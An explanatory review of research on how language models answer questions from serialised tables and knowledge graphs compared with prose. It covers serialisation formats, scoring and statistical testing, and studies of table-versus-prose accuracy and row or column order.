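# Do language models read tables and knowledge graphs less reliably than plain text?

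## How tables and graphs are written into a prompt and compared with prose

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use such models to answer questions about material in the prompt, the text a model takes as its input, and much of that material comes from tables or knowledge graphs. Banks, hospitals and government offices keep many of their facts in tables. Search engines and research databases keep many of theirs in knowledge graphs, networks whose links each join two things by a named relation. Before a model can use a table or graph, a person or program must serialise it, which means writing it out as a string of characters. The practical question is whether models answer less reliably from a serialised table or graph than from prose that states the same facts.

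Serialisation is necessary because a model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. For English, OpenAI gives a rule of thumb of about four characters to a token in *Understanding and counting tokens*. A table has two dimensions, so cells that sit directly above one another in a column can end up dozens of tokens apart in the sequence. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Table Processing*, note that swapping two tokens in a sentence usually changes its meaning, while many tables keep their meaning when their rows or columns are reordered, and that reading a table depends heavily on the header names. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Table Agents*, point out that models struggle with reordering because they encode each token's position, so the same rows in a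 new order are a different input. They think serialisation inevitably destroys some of a table's structure, however much text a model can take in.

A knowledge graph is an unordered set of triples, each stating one fact in the form subject, relation, object. The prompt normally includes only a subgraph, the part relevant to the question. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge*, warn that converting a graph to text can lose information, as it can with a table.

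### One table, six serialisations

Nandakishore (2026), in *JTON*, a proposal for a more compact relative of the data format JSON, starts from a table of three people, each with an id, a name and a score. As a Markdown table, with vertical bars between the cells and a dashed line under the header, it looks like this:

```
| id | name | score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 95 |
| 2 | Bob | 87 |
| 3 | Carol | 92 |
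```

CSV, the plain export format of spreadsheets, has only commas and line breaks:

```
id,name,score
1,Alice,95
2,Bob,87
3,Carol,92
```

JSON, which programs use to exchange data, turns each row into a labelled record. Every value carries its own label, so the labels can come in any order, here with the name first:

```
[{"name":"Alice","id":1,"score":95},
{"name":"Bob","id":2,"score":87},
{"name":"Carol","id":3,"score":92}]
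```

HTML, the language of web pages, puts tags around every row and every cell:

```
<table>
<tr><th>id</th><th>name</th><th>score</th></tr>
<tr><td>1</td><td>Alice</td><td>95</td></tr>
<tr><td>2</td><td>Bob</td><td>87</td></tr>
<tr><td>3</td><td>Carol</td><td>92</td></tr>
</table>
```

As triples, with the person's name as the subject:

```
(Alice, id, 1)
(Alice, score, 95)
(Bob, id, 2)
(Bob, score, 87)
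(Carol, id, 3)
(Carol, score, 92)
```

And as template prose, which uses one fixed sentence pattern for every record:

```
Alice has id 1 and a score of 95. Bob has id 2 and a score of 87.
Carol has id 3 and a score of 92.
```

| Form | Tokens, roughly | What it repeats | What it leaves to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 25 | Commas | Which column a value belongs to |
| Template prose | 35 | The whole sentence pattern | Almost nothing |
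| Markdown | 40 | Bars and spaces | Which column a value belongs to |
| JSON | 42 | Every column name, in every row | Nothing within a record |
| Triples | 50 | The subject and the relation, in every fact | Nothing |
| HTML | 90 | Tags around every cell | Which column a value belongs to |

The JSON count is Nandakishore's. The others are estimates, made by splitting each string roughly as recent OpenAI tokenisers do. The usual rule of four characters per token gives much too low a count here. It would put the 44-character CSV version at 11 tokens, but nearly every digit group, comma and line break takes its own token.

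To interpret the 92 in the CSV version, a reader has to notice that it is third in its row and that "score" is third in the header. This is easy with three columns, but with twenty columns and several hundred rows, the header may be many thousands of tokens back. JSON repeats the label next to each value, which adds tokens in proportion to rows times columns. Nandakishore's table of 100 employees with four columns took 1,742 tokens in compact JSON and 3,342 with line breaks and indents. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports slightly better answers from JSON than from Markdown or LaTeX (the typesetting language of scientific papers), and suggests the repeated labels are the likely reason.

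HTML uses more tokens than Markdown or CSV, but it can express table structure that they can't. *LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) divides table structure into six features and checks which formats can express each one. One feature that HTML and LaTeX support but Markdown and CSV lack is the merged cell, such as a "Revenue" heading that spans the columns for two quarters. Across the paper's 1,089 synthetic tables, the average table took 149 tokens in CSV, 217 in Markdown, 227 in LaTeX and 392 in HTML. The difference shrinks when tables are only part of the prompt. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), a study of questions about long documents with many tables, found that Markdown used only 8–17% fewer tokens than HTML at similar accuracy, presumably because the text around the tables takes the same number of tokens in either format.

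Some choices remain after the format is chosen. All the table versions above are row-major, meaning they are written row by row. A column-major version goes column by column. *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) lists a JSON variant that does this, with one list of cells under each column name. This avoids repeating the column names, but "Carol" and "92" are then in different lists, connected only by being third in each. Triples require choosing which column supplies the subject. The name works here because no two people share one, but if there were two Alices, the id would have to be used instead.

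Prose varies at least as much as tables and graphs do. *Talking with Tables for Better LLM Factual Data Interactions* (Oh et al., 2024) presents the same facts about footballers at four levels of structure. Natural text varies both wording and order from player to player, order-fixed text varies only the wording, template text fixes both, and the fourth version is a table. Template text is close to a table with long separators, so comparing a table with it leaves out much of what makes ordinary writing different. A result for "text" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers used.

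### What "less reliable" can mean

The most direct measure of whether models read tables and graphs less reliably than prose is the prose gap. This is accuracy with prose minus accuracy with the table or triples, on the same questions. A positive gap means the model does better with prose.

A format spread is the difference between the best and worst accuracy across several structured formats. A model can have a large spread and no prose gap. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, wrote the same invented facts as a Markdown list, plain attribute lines, flowing prose and a table, and asked five models to recall details. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku got 86.7% right with both prose and the table, so the prose gap was zero. It got 81.7% with the Markdown list and 38.3% with the plain lines, which held the same attributes without the markup. Testing only the plain lines would have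 suggested that the model reads structured data much less accurately than prose, even though it did equally well with the table.

Reliability can also mean giving the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions about a set of tables correctly, and again answers 70 correctly after someone shuffles the rows. It may have gained thirty correct answers and lost thirty others, and a user who asks each question once can't see this. Rewording the question can also change the answers, as can changes as slight as punctuation. Sclar and colleagues, whose work Eliav summarises, found that accuracy in some models moved by up to 76 points when only spacing, separators or capital letters changed.

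Neglect is a different failure. When a passage and a table in the same prompt give different figures for the same thing, a model may follow the passage regardless of which is more reliable. The same model may read tables well when they appear alone, so a study of neglect has to record which source the model followed, not just count correct answers.

### Scoring an answer

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so it depends on what counts as correct. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a collection of questions about passages of text, scored answers with two rules that most later work has adopted. Exact match gives a point only if the answer is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two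 answers. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough", exact match is 0. Without "the", the reference has four words, the answer has two, and they share two, so F1 is 4/6, or about 0.67. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most of the mismatches came from optional words such as "movement of" rather than real disagreement.

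F1 is also used for questions whose answer is a list. If a model is asked who scored above 90 in the example table and replies "Alice and Bob", one of the two names it gave is right (precision, one half), and it has found one of the two right names (recall, one half). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here also one half. Oh and colleagues score retrieval requests this way and use plain accuracy for sums. For counting questions, they report how far off the number was, so a lower score is better. Averaging over all of their tasks would mix incompatible measures.

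The scoring rule can change the size of a format effect. Across the five models that Kim and colleagues tested, HTML scored 0.812 and LaTeX 0.777 under strict matching, a difference of 3.5 points. When they compared only the numbers in the answers, with a small tolerance, the scores were 0.945 and 0.933, a difference of 1.2 points. Part of LaTeX's deficit thus seems to come from how the models phrased their answers, and 2.67% of the LaTeX responses could not be parsed, against 0.11% for HTML.

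A model can also misread a table and still answer correctly. In an example from *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to check a claim about evaluation scores and copied 0.714 from the table as 0.704. The other figure was 0.763, so its conclusion was still right and would count as a success under final-answer accuracy.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a paired comparison, a model answers the same question twice, with the same facts given in two different input formats. This controls for the difficulty of the question, but other differences between the two prompts have to be controlled separately.

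A fair comparison requires the table and the prose to contain the same information. Passages written for people usually contain more than a table does, and sometimes less, so Oh and colleagues removed the extra facts from their text. They turned tables into text for football and film data, and text into tables for a set of personal records. An exact match is not always possible, because some formats cannot represent everything. About three in five of Kim and colleagues' tables need merged cells, so the Markdown and CSV versions preserve less of the structure than the HTML ones. Markdown still scored 0.810, almost the same as HTML.

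The way the questions were made may explain that near-tie. GPT-5-mini wrote them, and Kim and colleagues kept only those for which two small models gave the same answer as GPT-5-mini. This filter removes faulty questions, but it also favours easy ones and may have thrown out questions for which a merged cell matters. People also tend to ask for lookups, maxima and totals when they write questions from a table, and about reasons and events when they write from a passage. Either habit biases the comparison. The wording of a question matters too, so Oh and colleagues wrote each type of request in three equivalent ways.

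The same information takes different numbers of tokens in different formats, so a researcher can match the information or the token count, but not both. In Eliav's corpus, prose took 1.22 times as many tokens as plain attribute lines, and the table took 1.37 times as many. At the largest size, the same facts took about 374,000 tokens as plain lines and 512,000 as a table. Researchers can still put the evidence at the same relative depth in every version, and Eliav placed the relevant fact 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through. If models do worse with the longer version, length may be the cause, although anyone who uses that format in practice will have the extra length too.

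A model asked for Ronaldo's nationality can answer from memory without reading the prompt, and be right in both formats. Such answers raise both accuracies and make a real gap look smaller. Eliav avoided this problem by using a script to invent 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures that no model could have seen in training.

The instruction and the scoring should also stay the same across formats. Kim and colleagues kept their prompt templates the same but added a short syntax guide for the new format they were proposing. This is reasonable for a format no model has seen, but it means they compared an explained format with unexplained ones. The scoring needs a rule for refusals too. At Eliav's largest size, three in four of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers from the Markdown version were statements that it had too little information, so dropping refusals instead of counting them as errors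 would give a quite different accuracy.

### A paired comparison, worked through

Suppose a study has done all this and asks a model 200 questions, once with the facts in prose and once with them in a table.

| | Right with the table | Wrong with the table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with prose | 125 | 25 | 150 |
| Wrong with prose | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Accuracy is 75% with prose and 70% with the table, a 5-point gap. Whether that gap is more than luck depends on the 40 questions the model got right in only one format, 25 with prose and 15 with the table. The 125 questions it got right in both formats and the 35 it got wrong in both don't affect the answer.

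*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) calls McNemar's test the standard test for comparing two classifiers on paired data. The test assumes that neither format is better, so it treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. It then gives the probability, or p-value, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. The usual formula squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which here gives (25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) works through the same split and gets a p-value of 0.1138. This formula is an approximation for large counts. The exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models on Yiddish, calculates the probability directly from the coin tosses and gives about 0.15 here.

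If the formats were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would turn up about one time in seven. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this gap is not significant. With 40 disagreements, the split would have had to reach 27 to 13, a gap of 7 points.

This result does not show that the formats are equally good, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +11 points, which is compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the table to a large one for prose. The test has low statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If prose were truly 5 points better and the model answered a fifth of the questions correctly in only one of the two formats, a test with 200 questions would detect the difference only about one time in three. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take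 about 625 questions. Card and colleagues found the same problem in widely used language benchmarks. One benchmark with 147 test items could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, while the improvements reported on it averaged 1.7. They add that significant results from such small tests tend to exaggerate the true difference.

The size of the gap alone does not settle the question either. If only 12 questions had been answered correctly in one format but not the other, 11 with prose and 1 with the table, the gap would still have been 5 points, but the exact p-value would have been about 0.006. Readers cannot run the test if a study publishes the two accuracies but not the number of such questions.

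Published comparisons often use far fewer than 200 questions. Nandakishore asked each of ten models 35 questions per format, and GPT-5.1 scored 71.4% with JSON and 62.9% with the compact alternative. That 8.6-point gap is three questions, and a net difference of three can't be statistically significant, however many questions the two formats disagreed on. Repeating the same questions adds less evidence than the number of answers suggests. Eliav's 60 answers per condition come from 20 questions asked three times each. Kim and colleagues also ran each question three times, then combined the three p-values with a method that assumes independent tests. Because the questions were the same each time, the combined values are probably too small.

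### Benchmarks with no prose condition

Many of the best-known tests of table reading don't include a prose version of the same facts. Microsoft's *Improving LLM understanding of structured data and exploring advanced prompting methods* describes an early example from 2024, which gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tables in several formats and set seven simple tasks, such as finding a cell or stating the size of a table. Delimiter-separated formats like CSV scored 6.76 percent below HTML, and the best overall accuracy was 65.43%. The first figure compares table formats and the second measures how hard the tasks were, so neither compares tables with prose. Some of the tasks, such as stating a table's size, could not have a prose version because a paragraph has no rows to count.

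Newer benchmarks match formats more carefully, but they also measure only the differences between those formats, not how they compare with prose. *TABVERSE* (2026) asks 700 questions over aligned HTML, LaTeX and Markdown versions of the same tables. In *TeleTables* (2026), which uses tables from telecommunications documents, Qwen2.5-32B scores 85.6% with HTML and 83.6% with both JSON and Markdown. Kim and colleagues compare six formats using paired tests.

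Low scores on a table benchmark do not by themselves show that models cannot read tables. On HiTab, a set of real tables with layered headers, the best format in Kim and colleagues' experiment reached an exact match of 0.295, against 0.81 on their synthetic tables. The HiTab questions may be hard in any form, the strict scoring may reject answers that a person would accept, or the layout of the tables may be at fault. Separating the effect of layout from the other two would require asking the same questions about the same facts written as sentences.

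## Tables compared with prose that states the same facts

In *Table-GPT*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons to expect language models to read tables badly. First, models learn mostly from natural-language text. Second, text runs in one direction, but reading a table often requires looking down columns as well as along rows. Third, the order of rows and columns usually carries no meaning, unlike word order. They concluded that general models needed further training on tables.

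They supported the argument with two tests of GPT-3.5. In the first, they emptied one cell in each of 1,000 real tables and asked the model for its row and column. When they left the bars around the empty cell, the model named the correct row 87% of the time but the correct column only 30%. When they also removed a bar, a common fault in exported files, column accuracy fell to 26%. In the second, they asked which column held a value that occurred only once in the table, and the model answered correctly 46% of the time.

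The difference between 87% and 30% fits the point about two dimensions, since a row's label is on the same line as the gap, but a model has to work out the column from position. However, Li and colleagues did not ask any of these questions about prose, and their argument contrasts tables with text in general. Each of their three reasons looks weaker when tables are compared with sentences that state the same facts.

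Most training text is prose, but it also includes many tables. Li and colleagues remark that Markdown tables are abundant on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and that GPT models presumably learned from them. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists other sources, including HTML and Markdown tables in web pages, LaTeX tables in scientific documents, and the large amount of JSON in program code. Tian and colleagues note that many training sets include substantial amounts of table data. Kim and colleagues cite the training mix of Meta's LLaMA, in which 4.5% of the text came from GitHub and 2% from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site whose users write in Markdown. Only a fraction of that text is tables.

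Serialising a table separates cells that were neighbours in a column, but prose separates the same values too. To find the highest score in thirty sentences about thirty pupils, a model has to collect one number from each sentence, just as it would from each row. The distance between the values and labels that a question needs seems to matter more than the loss of the two-dimensional layout. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026), row-major text worked better for tall tables and column-major text for wide ones, which supports this.

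Li and colleagues found that GPT's predictions changed when they reordered a table's columns, which is a defect. But order can be irrelevant in prose too. A list of sentences about footballers keeps its meaning when shuffled, and a model that is sensitive to irrelevant order could make errors on either format.

The argument gives good reasons to expect models to make mistakes with tables, but much weaker reasons to expect more mistakes than with prose that states the same facts. Whether they make more has to be tested.

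### Six kinds of request, in prose and in tables

Oh and colleagues ran the most detailed test, in a paper whose later version is titled *Better Think with Tables*. They expected tables to help because people often make a table when a task has several conditions to track.

They used 100 records from each of their three collections: footballers, films and people with invented personal details. They acknowledge that the personal records, which began as AI-written text, are less cleanly matched than the others, because an irrelevant fact stays in if it shares a sentence with a relevant one.

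Each request had two conditions, such as "nationality is Argentina" and "preferred foot is left foot", joined by "and" or "or". The six types of request were to list the matching records, delete them, replace one value in them, pick the one that ranked highest on some attribute, add up a number across them, and count them. Each type had 600 prompts, made from 100 pairs of conditions, two ways of joining them and three wordings. The eight models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemma 2 27B.

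The averages over all eight models and three collections were as follows. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Request | Measure | Natural prose | Table | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List matching records | F1, % | 55.5 | 62.1 | 12% |
| Delete them | F1, % | 33.3 | 39.0 | 17% |
| Replace a value in them | F1, % | 8.5 | 20.5 | 141% |
| Pick the highest | Accuracy, % | 24.8 | 26.0 | 5% |
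| Add up a number | Accuracy, % | 12.1 | 13.3 | 10% |
| Count them | Average error (lower is better) | 6.42 | 5.52 | 14% |

The prose gap is therefore negative for every type of request, meaning that the models did better with tables on average. The table gave better results in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and request type. For listing and deleting, all eight models did better with the table. If the formats were equal, eight out of eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, although the models' results are not fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

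Oh and colleagues summarise the advantage as an average relative gain of 40.29%. Most of this comes from the replacement task, where a rise from a very low score of 8.5 to 20.5 counts as a gain of about 140%. Averaging the relative gains for the five tasks scored in percent gives about 37%, close to the published figure, but only about 11% without the replacement task. They also report an average gain of 5.34 percentage points, which is a better summary. Without the replacement task, it would be 3.7 points.

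Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for about half of the average gain across the eight models on the replacement task. Its score rose from 21.9 with prose to 70.4 with the table. The other seven models improved by an average of 6.7 points, though one of them, Llama, got slightly worse. Part of the difference between formats may come from writing the answer rather than reading the facts, because a model editing a table can answer with a table, while a model editing prose has to rewrite sentences.

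The gains in ranking and adding are only 1.2 points each, and scores were poor in both formats. When adding shirt numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.6% with prose and 39.9% with tables, and no other model reached 20% with either.

Adding conditions made listing harder but didn't consistently widen the gap between tables and prose. GPT-4's F1 on the footballers fell from 92.4 with one condition to 79.4 with five when it read prose, and from 94.6 to 86.5 when it read the table. Llama did better with the table for one or two conditions and with prose for three or more.

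The models' scores also varied less across the three wordings of a request when the facts came in a table, a benefit that a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

### Four steps from natural prose to a table

To find out how much of the difference between the table and natural prose comes from regularity, Oh and colleagues also tested the two versions in between, fixed-order text and template prose, on the footballers.

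| Request | Natural prose | Fixed order | Template prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List (F1, %) | 68.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Delete (F1, %) | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 |
| Replace (F1, %) | 12.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 29.8 |
| Highest (accuracy, %) | 30.9 | 29.9 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| Sum (accuracy, %) | 13.9 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 15.6 |
| Count (average error) | 8.05 | 7.40 | 6.92 | 6.28 |

Scores mostly rise from left to right. Template prose closes about 40% of the gap between natural prose and the table on listing, and more than 60% on counting. Much of the apparent advantage of tables over sentences therefore comes from their regularity. Anyone who wants to keep sentences can get some of the benefit by always writing them in the same pattern.

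Template prose beat the table by 0.7 points for picking the highest value and 0.9 points for sums. These margins are tiny, and results varied a lot between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models at both tasks, did better with template prose than with the table at picking the highest value (82.0% against 80.2%) and at sums (54.7% against 51.0%). It also counted more accurately from template prose, with an average error of 1.17 against 1.50, and listed matching records best from natural prose. GPT-4 did best with the table at both picking the highest value and sums.

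One possible reason is that template prose puts a label next to every value, so a model comparing a hundred shirt numbers doesn't have to keep track of the column. This is the only place where the two-dimensions argument could still apply to a comparison with prose, but the data are too limited to say whether it does.

The last step, from template prose to table, is much bigger than the earlier steps only in the replacement task. The score doubles at that step, which again suggests that something about producing the answer plays a part.

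### Missing values, and why tables might help

Real records often have gaps. Oh and colleagues randomly removed between 10% and 90% of the footballers' attribute values and asked GPT-4o to list matching players. With complete data, the table, JSON and triples gave similar results. At every level of missing data, GPT-4o did best with the table, followed by natural prose, and did worse with JSON and triples.

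They attribute this to the table's fixed schema, the set of columns that every row shares. This seems a reasonable explanation for the table's good result, but it doesn't explain why prose beat JSON and triples, since prose has no fixed schema either. The test also covers only one model and one collection. When the researchers repeated it for counting and adding, GPT-4o improved as data went missing, because fewer players met both conditions and the right answer was more often at or near zero.

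A mixture of formats can help too. Putting a quarter of the footballers in a table and leaving the rest in prose raised average F1 for listing from 67.1 to 70.5. Putting them all in a table raised it to 73.5. With a quarter in a table, GPT-3.5 and Claude got slightly worse and Gemini gained 14 points, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect on a particular model.

To see why tables help, the researchers examined Llama 3.1 70B's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The average weight was 0.056 for the parts of the table and 0.025 for the matching sentences. They interpret this as better focus on the relevant content, but length may explain some of the difference. Attention weights add up to one, and the table states the same facts in fewer tokens, so each token can be expected to get a larger share even if the model reads both formats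 equally well.

They also tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both received only prose, and in one condition the prompt also told them to convert the text to a table internally before answering. Without that instruction, they listed matching players with F1 scores of 97.4 and 99.3 and got 81.7% and 82.5% of the sums right. The eight older models had averaged 13.9% on the same sums from prose. The instruction improved 8 of 12 results, mostly by less than a point, but made sums worse for both models.

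These figures suggest that tables would improve little on prose for simple listing, since a model that scores 99% from prose can gain at most one percentage point from a table. They don't measure the difference directly, because neither model received a table as input.

### Rewriting tables as sentences

Tables may help on regular records, but Cao and Liu (2025), who developed *TableMaster*, a method for answering questions about tables, recommend turning tables into words. They argue that a cell usually contains only a word, a short phrase or a number, and the information needed to interpret it is elsewhere, such as in a header. Models also learn from text with much richer context than table cells have, so sentences should suit them better.

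The method first picks out the rows and columns relevant to the question. A language model then writes a description of this smaller table, and the prompt includes both the description and the table. The model answers by reasoning in words or by writing a program.

Cao and Liu tested the description separately from the rest of their method on WikiTQ, a collection of several thousand questions about Wikipedia tables. Adding it to the table improved accuracy slightly, by about 1.5 points for the weaker models, and descriptions from a stronger model helped more. In the complete method with GPT-4o mini, leaving out the description lowered accuracy from 78.13% to 75.78% on WikiTQ and from 90.12% to 89.23% on TabFact, where the task is to judge whether a statement about a table is true.

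Both comparisons test a table alone against a table plus a description. Cao and Liu never gave the models the description alone, so their results can't show that models read sentences more reliably than tables. The gain might come from seeing the facts twice, or from having an initial interpretation of the table to build on. The results do show that adding sentences to a table can help, which is consistent with the finding that models do worse when prose replaces the table.

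Cao and Liu also found that calculation is a large part of the difficulty. When GPT-3.5 reasoned in words, its accuracy was 72.4% on WikiTQ questions that needed no calculation and 20.1 points lower on those that did. Restating a table as prose wouldn't remove the need to calculate, which may be why both formats did so badly on sums in the test with footballers.

*Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) comes closer to comparing tables with prose. The researchers kept the tables but turned some of their columns into sentences. GPT-4o chose the columns and drafted sentence templates, which the researchers lightly corrected. Software then filled in the values, put the sentences in a single new column and removed the original columns. A table of products, for example, might keep its id column and have one cell per row saying who sells the product and for how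 much. Both versions contained the same facts and were tested with the same 1,628 questions.

All the models that read the table directly did a little worse when given the same facts as sentences. GPT-4o fell from 45.4% to 41.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52.1% to 50.8%, and Qwen3-235B from 38.2% to 36.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in all seven groups of questions, by 1.3 to 7.7 points, or about 4.7 points on average weighted by group size.

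Some of these differences are better supported than others. GPT-4o's drop is a net loss of 56 questions, which would be statistically significant unless the model changed between right and wrong on more than about half of the 1,628 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's net loss of 21 would be significant only if it changed on fewer than about 115. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many answers changed. On tables with at most five columns, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B did slightly better with the sentences.

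They also varied which columns they rewrote as sentences, but only for GPT-4o and one group of questions. Rewriting only the columns that the question asked about gave the best result, 46.5%, while rewriting only the others gave 43.3%. This would be expected if sentences help by putting a label next to the value in question. However, the published percentages correspond to a set of 282 questions, so the best and worst choices of columns differ by only 12 questions.

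The study found a much larger effect on systems that don't read the table themselves. When a model instead wrote a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and software ran it, accuracy was 69.1% on the original tables and 38.7% on the ones with sentences. The accuracy of a more elaborate system of the same kind fell from 69.6% to 24.1%. On the original tables, both systems were much more accurate than any of the three models in the main comparison that read the table themselves. For sums and rankings over a table, the strongest reason to keep the data structured may be that a program can process it.

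### Long nested structures

The most striking evidence of weakness comes from *StrucText-Eval* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compared models with people. It tested models on eight structured formats, including CSV, JSON, Markdown, LaTeX and a simple notation for trees. The 29 tasks ranged from finding a syntax error to joining two tables or calculating the height of a tree. A program generated the questions and filled the structures with meaningless strings, so models couldn't rely on world knowledge.

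On the standard questions, the best open model scored 74.9%. The harder set has deeper and wider structures, which average more than 16,000 characters and reach about 100,000. On these, the best open model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 45.8%, GPT-4o scored 51.1%, and people scored 92.6%.

These people were three of the researchers, who knew the material well. Each answered the same 500 questions, taking about two minutes per question. The models' scores also depended heavily on the prompt. With three worked examples, GPT-4o rose from 51.1% to 69.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 11.2% to 53.0%. A few examples are unlikely to improve a model's ability to read nested data that much, so some of the errors presumably came from misinterpreting the task. The three shortest examples available did not help GPT-4o, which scored 49.7% with them.

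Correct answers on the hard set averaged more than 1,100 characters, and an answer got no credit if its similarity to the reference fell below 75%. People did best, at 95% or more, on tasks that mostly required copying part of the document. On joins and statistical questions, GPT-4 scored above 88%, about as well as people did. Much of the gap between people and models therefore comes from finding and reproducing long passages.

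Gu and colleagues had no prose condition, and many of their tasks couldn't have one, since a paragraph has no tree height, for example. Writing out a tree of random strings in sentences would probably make the task harder for both people and models. Their results show that 2024 models were far worse than careful people at long nested structures, but not that the models would have done any better with prose.

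One of their checks bears on the argument for rewriting tables as sentences. Graduate students replaced the meaningless strings in 928 of the standard questions with realistic content, such as athletes and their events, and most models scored within about three points of their earlier results. If meaningless cells were a major obstacle, as Cao and Liu suggest, scores should have improved more. However, the students did not add the connecting words that a sentence would provide.

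### Which models the evidence covers

| Test | Newest models | Did models get the same facts as prose? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | No |
| Oh and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes, at three levels of regularity |
| Cao and Liu | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B | Only in addition to the table |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B | Some columns only |
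| Gu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | No |
| *TABVERSE* | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | No |
| *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Eliav | Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes |

The best evidence that models do better with tables than with prose comes from models that were current in 2024. Most tests on 2026 models compare table formats with one another. In *OfficeQA Pro*, for example, models search a large collection of office documents and answer questions about them. GPT-5.4 answered 51.1% of the questions correctly with HTML tables, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 57.1%. These scores are weak evidence of how well models read tables, because the models also had to find the right document and there was no prose version to compare with.

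The exception is Eliav, who designed the four versions of the same invented facts to separate two explanations. If structure in general helps, a Markdown list should do about as well as a table, and both should beat prose. If only the table layout helps, the table should beat both the list and prose. Claude Haiku's tie between prose and the table at 128,000 tokens fits neither explanation, but each score rests on only 20 different questions, so a real difference of several points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

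Eliav's questions also asked models to recall single details, whereas Oh and colleagues asked them to filter, edit and add up records. The tie between prose and table might therefore reflect better models or easier questions. Repeating the six requests on a current model, with both formats as input, would separate these explanations. Listing would probably reveal little, because o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash already scored almost perfectly from prose. Replacing values leaves more room for a difference, since the same two models scored only 43.1 and 59.5.

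## How row order, headers and format change a table's errors

Models sometimes do better with a table than with prose, as they did on the records of footballers and films. The way a table is serialised as text affects both how many errors they make and what kind.

### Two links in every lookup

A lookup question identifies a row and a column and asks for the cell where they meet. In the example table of Alice, Bob and Carol, "What is Bob's score?" requires the model to find Bob's row, find the score column and return the value that belongs to both. The answer, 87, is linked to "Bob" by its row and to "score" by its column. Here is the table in row-major order:

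```
Column order: id name score
1 Alice 95
2 Bob 87
3 Carol 92
```

The link to Bob is easy to recover, because "Bob" and 87 are side by side. The link to "score" depends on position, as in the CSV version. Column-major order, with each name in front of its values, reverses the difficulty:

```
Column id: 1 2 3
Column name: Alice Bob Carol
Column score: 95 87 92
```

Now 87 is in a list that starts with "score", but only its position links it to "Bob".

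Whether row-major or column-major text is harder to read depends on the table's shape. In a table with 4 rows and 64 columns, row-major text might require matching the 41st name to the 41st value, while column-major text only requires telling four positions apart. In a table with 64 rows and 4 columns, column-major text is harder. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues use the term relational locality to describe how each writing order keeps one relation together and leaves the other to be worked out from position. They predicted that adding columns would reduce accuracy most for row-major text and that adding rows would reduce it most for column-major text.

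### Five table shapes

*Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* tested the prediction on 256-cell tables in five shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. Each shape had 300 tables of random values, and each table was written in both orders. The models answered the same question about both versions. The question gave a value in one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, its programming variant Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5 Mini, all small open models, and the prompt told them to return only the value.

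The table gives accuracy with column-major text minus accuracy with row-major text, in points, for three of the five shapes.

| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

Row-major text scored 42 to 54 points higher than column-major text on the tallest tables, and column-major text scored 35 to 59 points higher on the widest. These gaps are much larger than the average difference of about 5 points that Oh and colleagues found between tables and prose. On square tables, the two Qwen models showed no clear difference between the orders, but Phi did much better with column-major text, so the table shape at which column-major text becomes better depends on the model.

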